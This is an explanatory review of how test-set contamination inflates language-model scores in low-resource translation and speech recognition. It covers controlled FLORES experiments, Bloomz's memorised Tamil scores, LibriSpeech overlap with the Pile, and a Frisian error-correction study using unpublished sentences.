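A badly contaminated test does more damage in a low-resource language because there may be no other test to compare it with. Uppadhyay and colleagues report that 36% of the languages in their audit appear in only one dataset, but they also give the number as 48 out of 219, which is 22%. An evaluator who suspects that an English test has leaked can use another one, but in many of these languages the only alternative is to write a new test.

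## Does seeing the test raise the score in a language the model barely knows?

In the one experiment that tested this directly, an 8-billion-parameter model saw translation test items up to 100 times and gained almost nothing in three languages that were otherwise absent from its training data. The same exposure raised its scores by up to 30 BLEU points in languages it knew. But a different model, which had trained on FLORES, scores 88 BLEU on that test when translating from English into Tamil, and less than 1 on other Tamil texts. These results suggest that score inflation is worst in languages with some training text but not much.

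Both studies used translation, the most common task in evaluations of the least-resourced languages. In the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues, it makes up 29% of evaluations in that group, ahead of text classification at 25%.

### Adding test items on purpose

*Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* describes experiments on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, each trained on 325 billion tokens. About 60% of the training text was English, 35% was in eight other languages, and 5% consisted of sentences paired with their translations. The experiments worked like this:

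1. The researchers searched the training data for the test items. They dropped an item from the test if one continuous match covered more than 70% of its source sentence or of its translation.
2. They trained a clean model and saved copies of it along the way.
3. They went back to a saved copy and resumed training with test items mixed in. Each item appeared 1, 10 or 100 times, as the source sentence alone, the translation alone, or both together in the format used in the test.
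4. They compared the finished model with the clean one.

The contaminated and clean models shared their early training and the order of their data, so most of the difference between them should come from exposure to the test items. But the researchers could do only one run per condition, and scores for single language pairs fluctuated during training, so small differences may be noise.

When the training data included both the test's source sentences and their translations, scores rose by up to 30 BLEU points in the 8B model and about 9 in the 1B model. From English into Czech, the 8B model scored 22.7 without exposure, 25.7 after one copy late in training, 33.9 after ten and 44.9 after a hundred.

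Some of the gain could be real improvement, since professionally translated sentences are good training material. To check, the researchers tested the models on the following year's test, which they had not added to the training data. From English into Ukrainian, 100 copies added late in training raised the score by 18.3 points on the exposed test and 2.9 on the new one. If the two tests respond similarly to better translation, about 15 of the 18 points are score inflation.

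The effect also depended on when the copies appeared in training. When they all came at one point, scores jumped by as much as 60 points, then fell back as training continued. Copies spread through training had the most lasting effect. This is probably closer to what happens in low-resource languages, where temperature sampling repeatedly shows the model the same few texts.

### One side or both

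Seeing only the source sentences or only the translations had small and inconsistent effects. From English into Czech, 100 late copies of the source sentences added 0.2 points and 100 copies of the translations added 3.4, compared with 22.2 for the two together.

This weakens the argument about shared sources, at least for translation, because a Wikipedia article or local news story usually contains only the source text or its translation, not both. Training on every article in the Yoruba Wikipedia might hardly change a model's score on a Yoruba translation test, even if most of the test came from those articles. Bible verses and copies of the finished test pose a greater risk because they can supply both the text and its translation.

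Test data can inflate scores even when the source and its translation appear in separate places. The researchers inserted the two as separate, unconnected texts. A single copy of each, added late in training, inflated scores more than the translation alone did, though less than a proper pair. The effect was larger when the model processed both texts in the same batch, the group of examples it learns from in one step. Test sets often store each language in its own file, so a leak could well take this form.

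### Three languages left out of training

The most relevant experiment here used Acehnese, a language of Indonesia, and Wolof and Yoruba, from West Africa. The researchers deliberately included no text in these languages in the training data except the test items, which came from FLORES. The table shows the 8B model's BLEU scores for translation into English.

| Copies of each test item | Acehnese | Wolof | Yoruba |
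|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.095 | 1.521 | 1.445 |
| 1 | 0.328 | 1.417 | 1.204 |
| 10 | 0.558 | 1.633 | 1.361 |
| 100 | 0.722 | 1.776 | 1.345 |

A score of 1 or 2 means the output has almost nothing in common with the correct translation. The Acehnese score rose more than sevenfold, but the translations were still useless. Forgetting does not explain the small gains, because scores rose by only 1 to 3 points even right after the model saw the test data.

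This is surprising, because the answers were in English, the language the model knew best, and it had seen each of them many times. The most likely explanation is that it could not tell the Yoruba sentences apart well enough to connect each one to its translation. The researchers conclude only that a model needs some grasp of a language before contamination has a measurable effect, at least at the sizes they studied.

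The result probably applies less to Yoruba, for which Yu and colleagues had 258 million tokens, than to the many African languages with fewer than a million.

The experiment also stopped at the end of pretraining. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* reports that an advantage that has faded by that point can return in post-training. When the models in that study learned by imitating worked answers, the advantage appeared only on the exposed test. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, also raised scores on related tests. Fine-tuning the 8B model to translate Yoruba might therefore have revealed an advantage that the pretraining scores did not show, although the models in that study already knew the language of the test.

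### The FLORES items that were already in the data

Before adding anything, the researchers had to discard 900 of the 3,036 FLORES items (30%) because they overlapped with the training data. They discarded only 7% of the items from the other translation test. Most matches involved just one side of an item, according to their appendix, which doesn't specify which side it was in FLORES.

The matches were probably on the English side. The training data had no planned text in the other three languages, and the total of 900 is exactly 300 per language, as expected if the same 300 English sentences matched each time. FLORES took those sentences from public websites, so copies in an English corpus are unsurprising. *Agaram 2.5B* also found more of the English side than of the Tamil side.

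### Into English and out of it

In the languages the model did know, contamination usually inflated scores more for translation out of English than into it. This table shows how many BLEU points the 8B model gained from 100 copies of the test sentences and their translations late in training.

| Language | Training text (billion tokens) | English into the language | The language into English |
|---|---|---|---|
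| Russian | 56.0 | 12.2 | 9.7 |
| German | 30.5 | 16.6 | 14.0 |
| Japanese | 8.9 | 4.9 | 12.5 |
| Chinese | 5.7 | not reported | 12.8 |
| Czech | 5.7 | 22.2 | not reported |
| Ukrainian | 3.6 | 18.3 | 13.2 |
| Hebrew | 1.4 | 15.3 | 21.3 |

Without contamination, the model was generally worse at translating out of English than into it. For Ukrainian, it scored 22.0 when translating from English and 27.6 when translating into English, and contamination raised these scores by 84% and 48%. The researchers infer that once a model knows a language well enough to benefit from contamination, it benefits more where it was weaker.

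Hebrew gained more points when translated into English, although its percentage gain was still larger out of English. Japanese is an exception by both measures. Its scores out of English were very low throughout, perhaps partly because of how BLEU counts words in a language written without spaces.

The gains out of English are largest for Czech and smaller for languages with either much more or somewhat less text. This is weak evidence that the gains peak at a middling amount of text, because the language pairs used different test sentences and probably had different amounts of translated training text. A more serious problem is that the experiment tested nothing between Hebrew's 1.4 billion tokens and almost zero, the range where most low-resource languages fall.

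### A model that trained on FLORES

Evidence from Bloomz, a multilingual model whose developers trained it on FLORES, fills part of this gap. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version on 997 FLORES sentences, in every direction between 15 languages. They compared it with Llama 3.1 8B, which they treated as uncontaminated. Ahuja and colleagues' test of item order flagged Llama 3.1 on FLORES as well, so it may not be entirely free of contamination, but nobody has reported deliberately training it on the test.

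Bloomz scored between 40 and 90 BLEU when translating into eight languages, including English, French, Tamil and Odia, a language of eastern India. Llama reached 30 to 40 only in a few well-resourced languages. Bloomz scored about zero when translating into Bambara, Fon, Kikuyu, Ewe and Maori.

The next table compares some of these scores with the languages' shares of the pretraining data, which come from BigScience's model card, *BLOOM LM* (2022). Bloomz was made from the BLOOM family of models. The scores for Tamil, Malayalam and Odia are for translation from English, while the others summarise results from all the source languages.

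| Target language | BLEU on FLORES | BLEU on two other tests | Share of BLOOM's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 87.6 | 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.20% |
| Malayalam | 75.4 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.10% |
| Odia | 69.2 | 1.9 and 1.0 | 0.04% |
| Assamese | up to about 50 | not tested | 0.01% |
| Fon | about 0 | not tested | 0.0002% |
| Bambara and Kikuyu | about 0 | not tested | 0.00004% |

Bloomz can hardly translate into Tamil, so nearly all of its superb FLORES score for Tamil is inflation. A model can therefore benefit from having seen the test even in a language it can't translate into. It seems to need only enough text in the language to have learned to write it.

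For Bloomz, that point is between 0.0002% and 0.01% of the training data. If the percentages refer to BLOOM's 1.5 terabytes of text, this is between 3 and 150 megabytes. Three megabytes is slightly less text than a complete Bible. Yoruba (0.006%), Igbo (0.001%) and Zulu (0.001%) fall within that percentage range, but Tan and colleagues did not test them.

The amount of text may not fully explain the difference. Nobody has specified which translation directions Bloomz trained on, so it may have had less practice at producing Bambara than Tamil. It had not trained on Ewe or Maori. Recall also did not simply increase with the amount of text, because scores into Spanish were only about as high as those into Assamese, which had far less text.

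Related languages might help too. Assamese is closely related to Bengali, which has 50 times as much text as Assamese in BLOOM's data. Kikuyu is related to Swahili, which has only twice as much text as Assamese.

### What sets off the recall

Bloomz recalled memorised translations even when the source was in a language it barely knew. It got middling scores when translating from Bambara, Fon and Kikuyu into the languages it had memorised. From Ewe and Maori, it scored above 10 BLEU into a few languages, outperforming Llama.

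This seems to contradict the Yoruba experiment, where the model could not recall even English sentences. The difference may arise because FLORES is multi-way parallel, so Bloomz could have trained on the same Tamil sentence paired with many sources, some of which it understood well. In the Yoruba experiment, each English sentence was paired with at most three sources, all in languages the model didn't know.

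Tan and colleagues tested how closely the source sentences had to match the originals for Bloomz to score well. They had Llama translate FLORES sentences from a third language, such as Portuguese, into the source language, and then had Bloomz translate the results into Tamil. When Llama's versions had moderate overlap with the original source sentences (20 to 50 BLEU), Bloomz still scored over 60. In a few cases the overlap was close to zero and Bloomz scored between 20 and 60.

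Closer wording did not always raise the score. Bloomz scored 79 on translations from Portuguese but 62 on paraphrases of the Vietnamese sentences, even though the paraphrases overlapped with the originals twice as much.

Tan and colleagues noticed that even garbled versions often kept names and numbers. For example, the garbled version of a sentence about a player's 60th goal of the season still mentioned a season and the number 60. They therefore replaced names, dates and numbers in about 640 sentences. Replacing one detail per sentence lowered Bloomz's scores by 5 to 10 BLEU points, and replacing all of them lowered its scores by 10 to 20.

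Bloomz's full drop in score overstates its loss of recall, because Tan and colleagues still marked the translations against the original references. If "Brazilian" becomes "Argentine" in the source, a correct translation loses points. Llama's scores also fell, by about 5 points with one change and 10 with all of them. Only the drop in Bloomz's scores beyond Llama's, between zero and about 10 points, can be evidence of memorised text.

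Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in their localised version of FLORES by changing the references too. They also ranked their 32 models on both the original and the changed sentences. For Yoruba into English, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99. If exposure to FLORES had inflated some models' Yoruba scores much more than others', the rankings should have differed. This result agrees with the controlled experiment, although the comparison would miss inflation that affected all the models equally.

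### Recall in directions the model never practised

In a multi-way parallel test, training on some language pairs can raise scores on others. Tan and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning Llama on FLORES translations between English and ten other languages, in both directions, and then testing it on pairs without English, such as Japanese and German.

BLEU rose by up to 16 points for most of these unpractised pairs, though it fell for translation into Vietnamese and Swahili. A second measure, COMET, uses a neural network to rate how well a translation conveys the right meaning. COMET scores fell for every target language except Maori and Xhosa, where the original model was already very poor. So the fine-tuned model often had a higher BLEU score while producing worse translations.

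Here the gains were larger for translation into English than out of it, the opposite of the pattern in the controlled experiment. One likely reason is that each English sentence was repeated as the correct answer for ten source languages, while each Xhosa or Tamil sentence was the answer for only one. When a whole multi-way test leaks, a model may therefore see the English references much more often than the others.

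### Memorising text without understanding it

A model might be able to repeat text in a language it hardly knows. *Shared Path* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in 95 languages by giving models the beginning of a passage from the training data and checking whether the models reproduced the next 15 tokens exactly.

The amount of training text in a language explained little of the variation in memorisation. In one model, the correlation between a language's token count and its rate of exact recall was only −0.13, on a scale from −1 to 1, and many low-resource languages had lower rates than high-resource ones. But when Luo and colleagues compared languages that the model represented in similar ways, those with less training text tended to have more memorised passages. Among these languages, the correlation was −0.24 for exact recall and −0.56 for a measure based on the probability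 of the correct continuation.

This complicates the idea that a model must know a language fairly well before it can memorise text in it, because a related language with plenty of training data may provide enough knowledge. But the pattern was inconsistent in mT5, another family of models, where the equivalent correlations for exact recall were between −0.15 and 0.12. Fifteen tokens can also be just a few words in a language that the tokeniser splits into small pieces, which would make exact recall easier. Luo and colleagues did not measure whether memorised text raised any test score.

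Specialised translation systems may behave differently from general models, so the Yoruba result may not apply to them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes research in which systems for extremely low-resource languages retrieved sentences from their training data, and BLEU scores did not reveal the problem. Such systems presumably train heavily on the few translations available.

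### Where the risk may peak

A simple formula shows why inflation could be highest in the middle. Let *b* be the chance that a model gets an unseen item right, and *m* the chance that, after exposure, it recalls the answer to an item it would otherwise have got wrong. Then

$$\text{inflation on exposed items}=m(1-b)$$

More text in a language should raise both *m* and *b*. At first, the increase in *m* matters more, because the model becomes able to use what it has seen. Later, *b* is so high that there is little left to gain. These numbers are invented:

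| Training text in the language | *b* | *m* | Inflation on exposed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 point |
| Some | 0.30 | 0.50 | 35 points |
| Plenty | 0.90 | 0.60 | 6 points |

If a fifth of each test had been in the training data, the whole-test figures would be 0.2, 7 and 1.2 points.

The idea that exposure to a test inflates scores most when a model has an intermediate amount of text in a language is inferred from separate studies, none of which varied the amount of text in one language while keeping exposure the same. The evidence that the effect grows as a model gets more text is better than the evidence that it later shrinks. The Yoruba experiment and Bloomz's scores in Bambara and Fon both suggest that exposure does little when a model has almost no other text in a language. The evidence for the later decline comes mainly from the difference between translating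 into and out of English, and from Ogunade's audit of AfriXNLI, where exposure appeared to inflate one model's scores more in Swahili than in English.

For translation, the fall in inflation may be slight. The 8B model's best clean score was 38.6 BLEU, from Hebrew into English, and contamination still raised it by 21 points. Even a good translation scores well below 100 BLEU, which leaves much room for inflation. A clear peak in inflation is more likely on tests with right and wrong answers, where strong models already score close to full marks.

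Tamil also shows that *m* can be high while *b* is almost zero. The peak could therefore occur in languages with far fewer resources than translation quality would suggest, possibly those with only tens of megabytes of text.

### What larger models might change

Larger models generally gain more from contamination. In the controlled translation experiment, when the training data included both the source text and its translation, average score inflation was 2.5 times as large in the 8B model as in the 1B model. The larger model was also more sensitive to a single copy. Luo and colleagues found exact recall of 0.3% in a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 1.6% in one with 13 billion.

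Models can also show traces of exposure to a test before their scores change. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small English models with up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. A single copy made the models noticeably better at predicting the test's text. The share of problems they solved, however, stayed close to normal with up to ten copies and jumped at around a hundred. The advantage disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

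If this jump comes after fewer copies in larger models, exposure that didn't raise an 8B model's score could raise a leading commercial model's. Leading commercial models also train on more text in more languages, so Yoruba may already have moved from the low end of the curve towards the middle, and Tamil past the peak. The languages most at risk would then be smaller than these studies suggest.

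Two other findings by Schaeffer and colleagues suggest a weaker effect. First, further training on fresh text reduced the effect of the test items. Leading models train on a great deal of text, but most of it is in high-resource languages, and the experiments do not show whether fresh English text would make a model less likely to recall a Yoruba sentence. Second, longer answers were harder to recall. Tokenisers often split words in low-resource languages into more pieces, so the same translation can be a longer sequence for the model to recall.

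There is little evidence from large commercial models. *From LLM to NMT* (2024) compares translations by Claude 3 Opus, a leading model at the time, on FLORES and on BBC texts that it had not seen. Claude's results relative to a specialised translation system differed between the two sets in a way that suggested it had trained on FLORES. The researchers could not tell whether this had measurably changed its scores. The BBC texts also differ from FLORES in subject and style, which may explain some of the difference in results.

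## What happened when speech recognition was tested on unpublished Frisian?

GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, cut a speech recogniser's errors in West Frisian by about a third, both on a public dataset and on sentences that were not available online. Hao and colleagues, who ran the experiment, concluded that the model was correcting errors and not just recalling text. The result on the unpublished sentences shows that the model can make gains of this size without having seen the test. The experiment can't measure how much seeing the test sentences in training would add, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the public ones were in the model's training data.

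### How a speech test leaks through text

Many speech tests use recordings of people reading existing sentences aloud, so the correct transcripts can be in a language model's training data even if the recordings are not.

Developers use language models for speech recognition in two main ways. Some connect the model to a program that processes the audio and have the model write the transcript. Others have an ordinary recogniser write several candidate transcripts and then use a language model to correct them. This second method is called generative error correction.

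*ASR Error Correction using Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example of the second method. A recogniser produced five candidate transcripts of a sentence about removing a stomach "without spilling its contents", and all five had "spinning" instead of "spilling". GPT-4 corrected the word. Anyone who knows English could make the same correction from context, but a model that had memorised the passage would make it too, and the result would look identical.

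Recordings can leak into training data too. Akeret recounts that when other researchers gave OpenAI's Whisper recogniser the title music of Swiss television programmes, it output "Untertitel von SWISS TXT", a credit for the company that subtitles them. Whisper was probably trained on those broadcasts. This kind of leak gives the model both the audio and its transcript. When Akeret trained Whisper on a Swiss German test set, for example, its error rate fell by about half. If only the text leaks, the model still has to connect it to the recogniser's output.

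### Where Common Voice gets its sentences

Hao and colleagues took their public test from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recordings of people reading sentences aloud. They write that its text comes mainly from Wikipedia, with additions from volunteers, which is true of the English text but apparently not of the Frisian.

Mozilla Common Voice announced in 2019 that it would start taking sentences from Wikipedia because volunteers could not supply enough. It wanted at least 2,000 hours of speech per language, with a different sentence in each four-second recording, so it needed 1.8 million sentences per language. Volunteers had collected 424,000 across 45 languages. Mozilla accepts only text that anyone may reuse without restrictions, and Wikipedia's licence restricts reuse, but Mozilla's lawyers concluded that it could take up to three random sentences per article.

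Collecting 1.8 million sentences at three per article requires at least 600,000 articles, and most Wikipedias are much smaller. Volunteers also have to write extraction rules for their language first. Wikipedia is therefore a more useful source for large languages than for small ones.

The current figures fit this explanation. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) gives the sources of the English sentences and also has datasheets for Spanish, German, Basque, Welsh, Breton and West Frisian.

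| Language | Share from Wikipedia | Largest source |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.4% | Wikipedia |
| English | 92.9% | Wikipedia |
| German | 77.5% | Wikipedia |
| Basque | 5.4% | A collection of books (82.1%) |
| Welsh | None listed | "covost" (86.0%) |
| Breton | None listed | The public office for the Breton language (about 68%) |
| West Frisian | None listed | Volunteers' uploads (94.8%) |

Each datasheet groups minor sources as "other", so a source that isn't listed may still have contributed some sentences. Welsh may also depend on Wikipedia indirectly. CoVoST is a dataset of translations made from Common Voice, so the Welsh sentences labelled CoVoST are probably translations of English ones, most of which came from Wikipedia. One of the sample sentences says that a village has a mayor-council form of government, which sounds like an encyclopedia. If these sentences are translations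 from Wikipedia, the Welsh test has inherited contamination from English.

Almost all the Frisian sentences came through a tool where volunteers upload text and review each other's submissions. Mozilla Common Voice's *sentence collector* documentation allows sentences from public-domain books and sentences that volunteers wrote themselves. Wikipedia sentences are not allowed, because the tool cannot enforce the limit of three per article. A maintainer explains this rule in *Sentence Approval Upvotes*, a thread on Mozilla's forum, and reports removing some Wikipedia sentences that had got in. A few others may have gone unnoticed.

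The rest of the Frisian text consists of 298 sentences from a newspaper column, used with the author's permission, and 271 from unnamed sources. Hao and colleagues used an older release, version 17.0, but its test sentences are probably almost the same as the current ones, since the Frisian test set had 3,171 recordings then and has 3,181 now. Even if all 271 sentences from unnamed sources came from Wikipedia and were in the test set, they would make up less than 9% of it, assuming each recording has a different sentence.

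The public dataset in this experiment is a poor example of the shared-source problem that Hao and colleagues describe, because Frisian speakers mostly wrote or gathered their own sentences. The largest languages in the table depend most on Wikipedia.

The Frisian sentences could still have leaked by another route. Every week, the upload tool exported its approved sentences to a text file in a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code that developers often use as training data. In the forum thread *Listening / Validating for Dutch language turns up a lot of Frysian*, a volunteer, SanderE, complained about Frisian recordings among the Dutch ones, and another member traced two of the sentences to the Frisian file in that repository. SanderE's complaint had quoted both sentences, which put another copy of them online.

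A model trained on this file would have been trained on the transcripts of most of the Frisian test. Data scarcity does little to explain this kind of leak, because Mozilla also published the sentences of larger languages in the same repository.

### How much English speech text has leaked

Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, compared Common Voice's English development and test sets with the Pile, a public corpus used to train many language models. They searched Wikipedia for each sentence and then checked whether the Pile contained the article. Of 32,796 sentences, 10,388 (32%) appeared word for word in Wikipedia articles included in the Pile.

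The real overlap may be much higher, because the search missed any sentence whose wording differed even slightly from the current article. Nearly 93% of the English sentences in the latest release come from Wikipedia, but that figure covers the whole collection, and the test set's mix may differ.

Tseng and colleagues found even more overlap for LibriSpeech, a popular English dataset made from audiobooks. The audiobooks are readings of texts from Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books, and the Pile includes many of the same books. The books in the Pile contain 6,873 of LibriSpeech's 11,126 development and test sentences, or 62%.

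### Why perplexity could not show contamination

Tseng and colleagues then looked for signs that models remembered the leaked sentences. They used *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts a text:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of words and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave word *i*, given the words before it. Lower perplexity is better. If a model gives every word a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

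The Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, had slightly lower perplexity on leaked LibriSpeech sentences than on the others. The researchers also trained simple models, which predict each word from the few before it, on text that contained neither group of sentences. These models also predicted the leaked sentences better, so the difference may come from the books in the Pile being more predictable than the ones it lacks, rather than from memorization.

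A model may have low perplexity on a sentence because it saw the sentence in training or because the sentence is easy to predict. One model's perplexity can't distinguish between these explanations, and the same problem affects other comparisons of matched and unmatched items. Distinguishing between them requires a second model that differs only in whether it saw the sentences in training.

### Adding the books on purpose

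Tseng and colleagues therefore trained their own models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, on 15 to 60 billion tokens. For the contaminated versions, they mixed in 82 books that contain LibriSpeech test or development sentences but were missing from the Pile. They trained the clean versions for the same number of steps without those books.

The leaked sentences became more probable in every comparison. In one, perplexity fell from 126.3 to 123.8. Training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the books twice lowered its perplexity by 4.7 on the leaked sentences and by only 0.8 on the others. Adding 82 different audiobook texts instead lowered it by 0.6 on the leaked sentences, so the larger drop did not come from training on more old books in general.

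The effect was greatest in the largest model. It stayed about the same when the researchers increased the total amount of training text, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues had found that further training weakened the effect of leaked mathematics problems.

To test whether this affected speech recognition, the researchers connected the language models to a program that processes audio and trained only the small part connecting them, using LibriSpeech's training recordings. The table shows word error rates with the 6.9-billion-parameter model, averaged over five runs. The "clean" sets have clearer speech than the "other" sets.

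| Part of LibriSpeech | Leaked sentences, clean model → contaminated | Other sentences, clean model → contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| Development, clean | 3.59% → 3.77% | 3.28% → 2.77% |
| Development, other | 6.51% → 5.93% | 7.39% → 7.01% |
| Test, clean | 3.94% → 3.50% | 3.96% → 3.61% |
| Test, other | 6.85% → 6.97% | 6.88% → 6.89% |
| Simple average | 5.22% → 5.04% | 5.38% → 5.07% |

The contaminated model did slightly better on average, but improved more on the sentences it had not seen. Memory of the leaked sentences can't explain that, and the differences may be mostly noise. Tseng and colleagues also read the errors and found no obvious difference in their patterns.

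Their explanation is that the recogniser keeps a short list of likely transcripts and picks the most probable one. Exposure raised the probability of the correct sentence, but usually not by enough to change the order of the list. The recordings also leave little uncertainty about the words. One of the models had a perplexity of about 125 on leaked sentences when it was given only text, while the recognisers' perplexity was below 2 with the audio.

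Generative error correction might be more vulnerable to contamination. The language model gets only the candidate transcripts, so when all of them are wrong, it has to rely on what it has learned about the language or on text it has memorised. GPT-5.1 also probably has far more than 6.9 billion parameters, and larger models tend to memorise more. The small effect in these recognisers therefore does not rule out a larger one for Frisian.

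### Looking for contamination in closed models

Outsiders can't repeat this experiment with GPT-5.1, but they can test a closed model by asking it questions. In *ASR Error Correction using Large Language Models*, researchers showed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a real test transcript next to a reworded version and asked which was real. They used 100 sentences from each of five English datasets.

GPT-4 scored 33% on LibriSpeech, 22% on a set of TED talks and 15% on a third public set. On two datasets with restricted access, it scored 2% and 9%. GPT-3.5 scored 14% or less on all five. Guessing between two sentences would normally give about 50%, so these scores are hard to interpret on their own. But GPT-4's higher scores on two of the public sets suggest some exposure to those datasets.

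Hao and colleagues point out that such quizzes may be unreliable for closed models, because developers build in safeguards against reproducing training text word for word. A model could fail the quiz even if the text still influences its corrections. The researchers decided to record new test sentences instead.

### The Frisian experiment

The system worked in four steps:

1. Hao and colleagues started with XLS-R, a speech model with a billion parameters that its developers had trained on about 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages. They fine-tuned it on 5.5 hours of Frisian from Common Voice.
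2. For each test recording, this recogniser produced its five most likely transcripts.
3. The researchers gave the five transcripts to a language model. They told it that it was an expert in Frisian and asked for a corrected transcript that stayed close to the original in sound and followed Frisian grammar.
4. In some versions, they also included 1, 3, 5 or 10 examples of corrections, taken from Common Voice's validation set.

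The public test was Common Voice's Frisian test set, which has 4.7 hours of recordings by 904 people. Hao and colleagues call the unpublished test the offline dataset. They took 103 of its sentences from a Frisian storybook after checking that no electronic version was online, and a native speaker wrote another 100 for the study. Four men, all native speakers, read the sentences in a sound-insulated laboratory, producing 811 recordings that total 1.5 hours.

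The next table shows the word error rates. For the language models, it gives the best result from any number of examples.

| Method | Common Voice | Offline dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 13.5% | 21.1% |
| Recogniser with a simple word-sequence model | 12.1% | 19.2% |
| Best of the five candidates | 9.6% | 18.0% |
| Correction by Qwen3-8B | 13.8% | 20.8% |
| Correction by GPT-5.1 | 8.9% | 13.8% |

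The "best of the five" row shows the error rate that would result if someone who knew the right answer always picked the closest candidate. GPT-5.1 got a lower error rate on both datasets by writing words that were in none of the candidates. When the researchers told it only to pick a candidate, its error rate on Common Voice was 12.1%, the same as with the simple word-sequence model.

The West Frisian sentence about twenty people at an information evening comes from Common Voice. All five candidates had the wrong first word, none had "mar" ("only"), and all split the last word in two. GPT-5.1 got the whole sentence right. It could have memorized the sentence from Mozilla's public file or worked out the words from its knowledge of Frisian.

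### Why similar gains point away from memory

The recogniser made more errors on the offline dataset to begin with, so the fair comparison is the share of errors that the correction removed:

$$\frac{13.5-8.9}{13.5}\approx 34\%\qquad\qquad\frac{21.1-13.8}{21.1}\approx 35\%$$

If half of GPT-5.1's gain on Common Voice had come from memorized sentences, and the two datasets were otherwise equally easy to correct, it would have removed only about 17% of the errors in the offline dataset. That would have left an error rate of about 17.5%, but the actual rate was 13.8%.

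The comparison with the five candidate transcriptions also suggests that GPT-5.1 did not rely heavily on memory. It beat the best candidate by 0.7 percentage points on the public Common Voice sentences and by 4.2 on the unpublished ones. Memory would help most when every candidate is wrong, so heavy reliance on it should have produced a larger lead on the public sentences.

Hao and colleagues also counted individual corrections. On Common Voice, GPT-5.1 fixed 1,751 of the recogniser's 3,866 errors (45%) and introduced 422 new ones. On the offline sentences, it fixed 1,129 of 2,627 (43%) and introduced 222. A model that remembered a sentence should fix more errors and introduce fewer. GPT-5.1 fixed a slightly larger share on the public Common Voice sentences, but about 19% of its changes there were mistakes, compared with 16% on the offline ones.

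GPT-5.1 improved 54.9% of the offline transcripts and 35.1% of the Common Voice ones. More of the offline transcripts probably had errors to fix, which would explain part of the difference. The share of transcripts made worse is a more useful measure. GPT-5.1 worsened 7.5% of the offline transcripts, while the simple word-sequence model worsened 11.3%. The simple model had learned from Common Voice text, so it was probably less suited to a storybook.

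### What the comparison leaves open

Hao and colleagues could not measure how many of the Frisian Common Voice sentences were in GPT-5.1's training data. If very few were, the experiment compared two sets of mostly unseen sentences, and similar gains would be unsurprising. The results would then be good evidence that GPT-5.1 can correct Frisian, but not of what happens when a Frisian test leaks into training data.

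The two datasets also differ in sentence length, which could hide some inflation. Judging from the error counts and error rates, Common Voice sentences average about 9 words and the offline ones about 15. A longer sentence gives a language model more context for working out a misheard word, so the offline errors may have been easier to correct.

If that is right, a little memory on the public side could have made up the difference. Let *g* be the share of errors that GPT-5.1 would remove from Common Voice without any exposure, and let *f* be the share of errors in sentences that it remembers and corrects completely. The total share removed is then

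$$f+(1-f)\,g$$

If *g* were 30%, an *f* of about 6% would be enough to raise the total to the observed 34%. The inflation would then be about half a percentage point of word error rate. The results therefore make it unlikely that memory explains most of the improvement, but an effect of this size could easily go undetected.

Other differences might work in the opposite direction. The example corrections came from Common Voice, so they should have helped more with Common Voice sentences. The offline candidates also contained more errors despite the quiet laboratory, probably because the recogniser had trained on Common Voice and the storybook sentences were less familiar. This gave GPT-5.1 less reliable text to work from. The net effect of these differences is unknown. A closer comparison would have the same four men read Common Voice sentences of similar length.

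Another weakness is that the test has only 203 sentences. Nearly all of them were recorded by four readers, so a rare word that GPT-5.1 doesn't know can cause the same error in all four recordings. The 811 recordings therefore provide less evidence than 811 different sentences would. Hao and colleagues give no margins of error, so a gap of a few percentage points between the two relative gains could be due to chance.

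The reported results also use the best prompt for each dataset, which had three examples for Common Voice and ten for the offline set. Choosing prompts by their test scores makes both results look slightly better than they should. The effect on the comparison is probably small, since adding more than three examples did not improve the Common Voice results.

The storybook sentences are a little less certain to be unseen than the 100 sentences written for the study, because a company could have scanned a printed copy of a book that is hard to find online. Hao and colleagues give only combined results, so readers can't check whether GPT-5.1 did equally well on both halves. Text evaluators who write new material face similar choices about what counts as unpublished.

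GPT-5.1's results may not apply to other models. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, made the Common Voice transcripts slightly worse and barely improved the offline ones. After fine-tuning on Frisian, it left 97.3% of the Common Voice transcripts unchanged, so it made too few corrections to tell whether they came from memory.

Frisian may also be an unusually favourable case for a small language, because it is closely related to Dutch and English and GPT-5.1 is proficient enough in it to repair its grammar. In the translation experiments, exposure helped models little in languages they could barely use, and a great deal in some that they could write but not translate. Speech recognition could follow the same pattern, but Hao and colleagues tested it in only one language.

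## How are text test sets built from unpublished material, and what do they cost?

Evaluators can get unseen test items by writing new ones, keeping part of a test private, or adding new sentences to an older public test. Developers can also delete test sentences from their own training data. Each method has gaps. Linguists at Meta wrote the translation test BOUQuET from scratch, but in most of its 275 languages it is an ordinary translated test. Another team withheld its Greek exam questions, which came from exam papers that were already online.

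New tests are still attractive because methods for detecting contamination can give very different results. Ahuja and colleagues' test of item order flagged FLORES as contaminated in all seven of their models. Uppadhyay and colleagues applied a different method to seven models and found signs of FLORES contamination in only 1.2% of model-language pairs.

### Writing a test from scratch

Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues (2025), in *BOUQuET*, describe how they had linguists write the test:

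1. Each linguist received a spreadsheet that laid out 250 sentences in paragraphs. It covered eight kinds of text, including dialogue, instructions, social media comments and opinion pieces. The guidelines told the linguists to create the sentences and not copy them.
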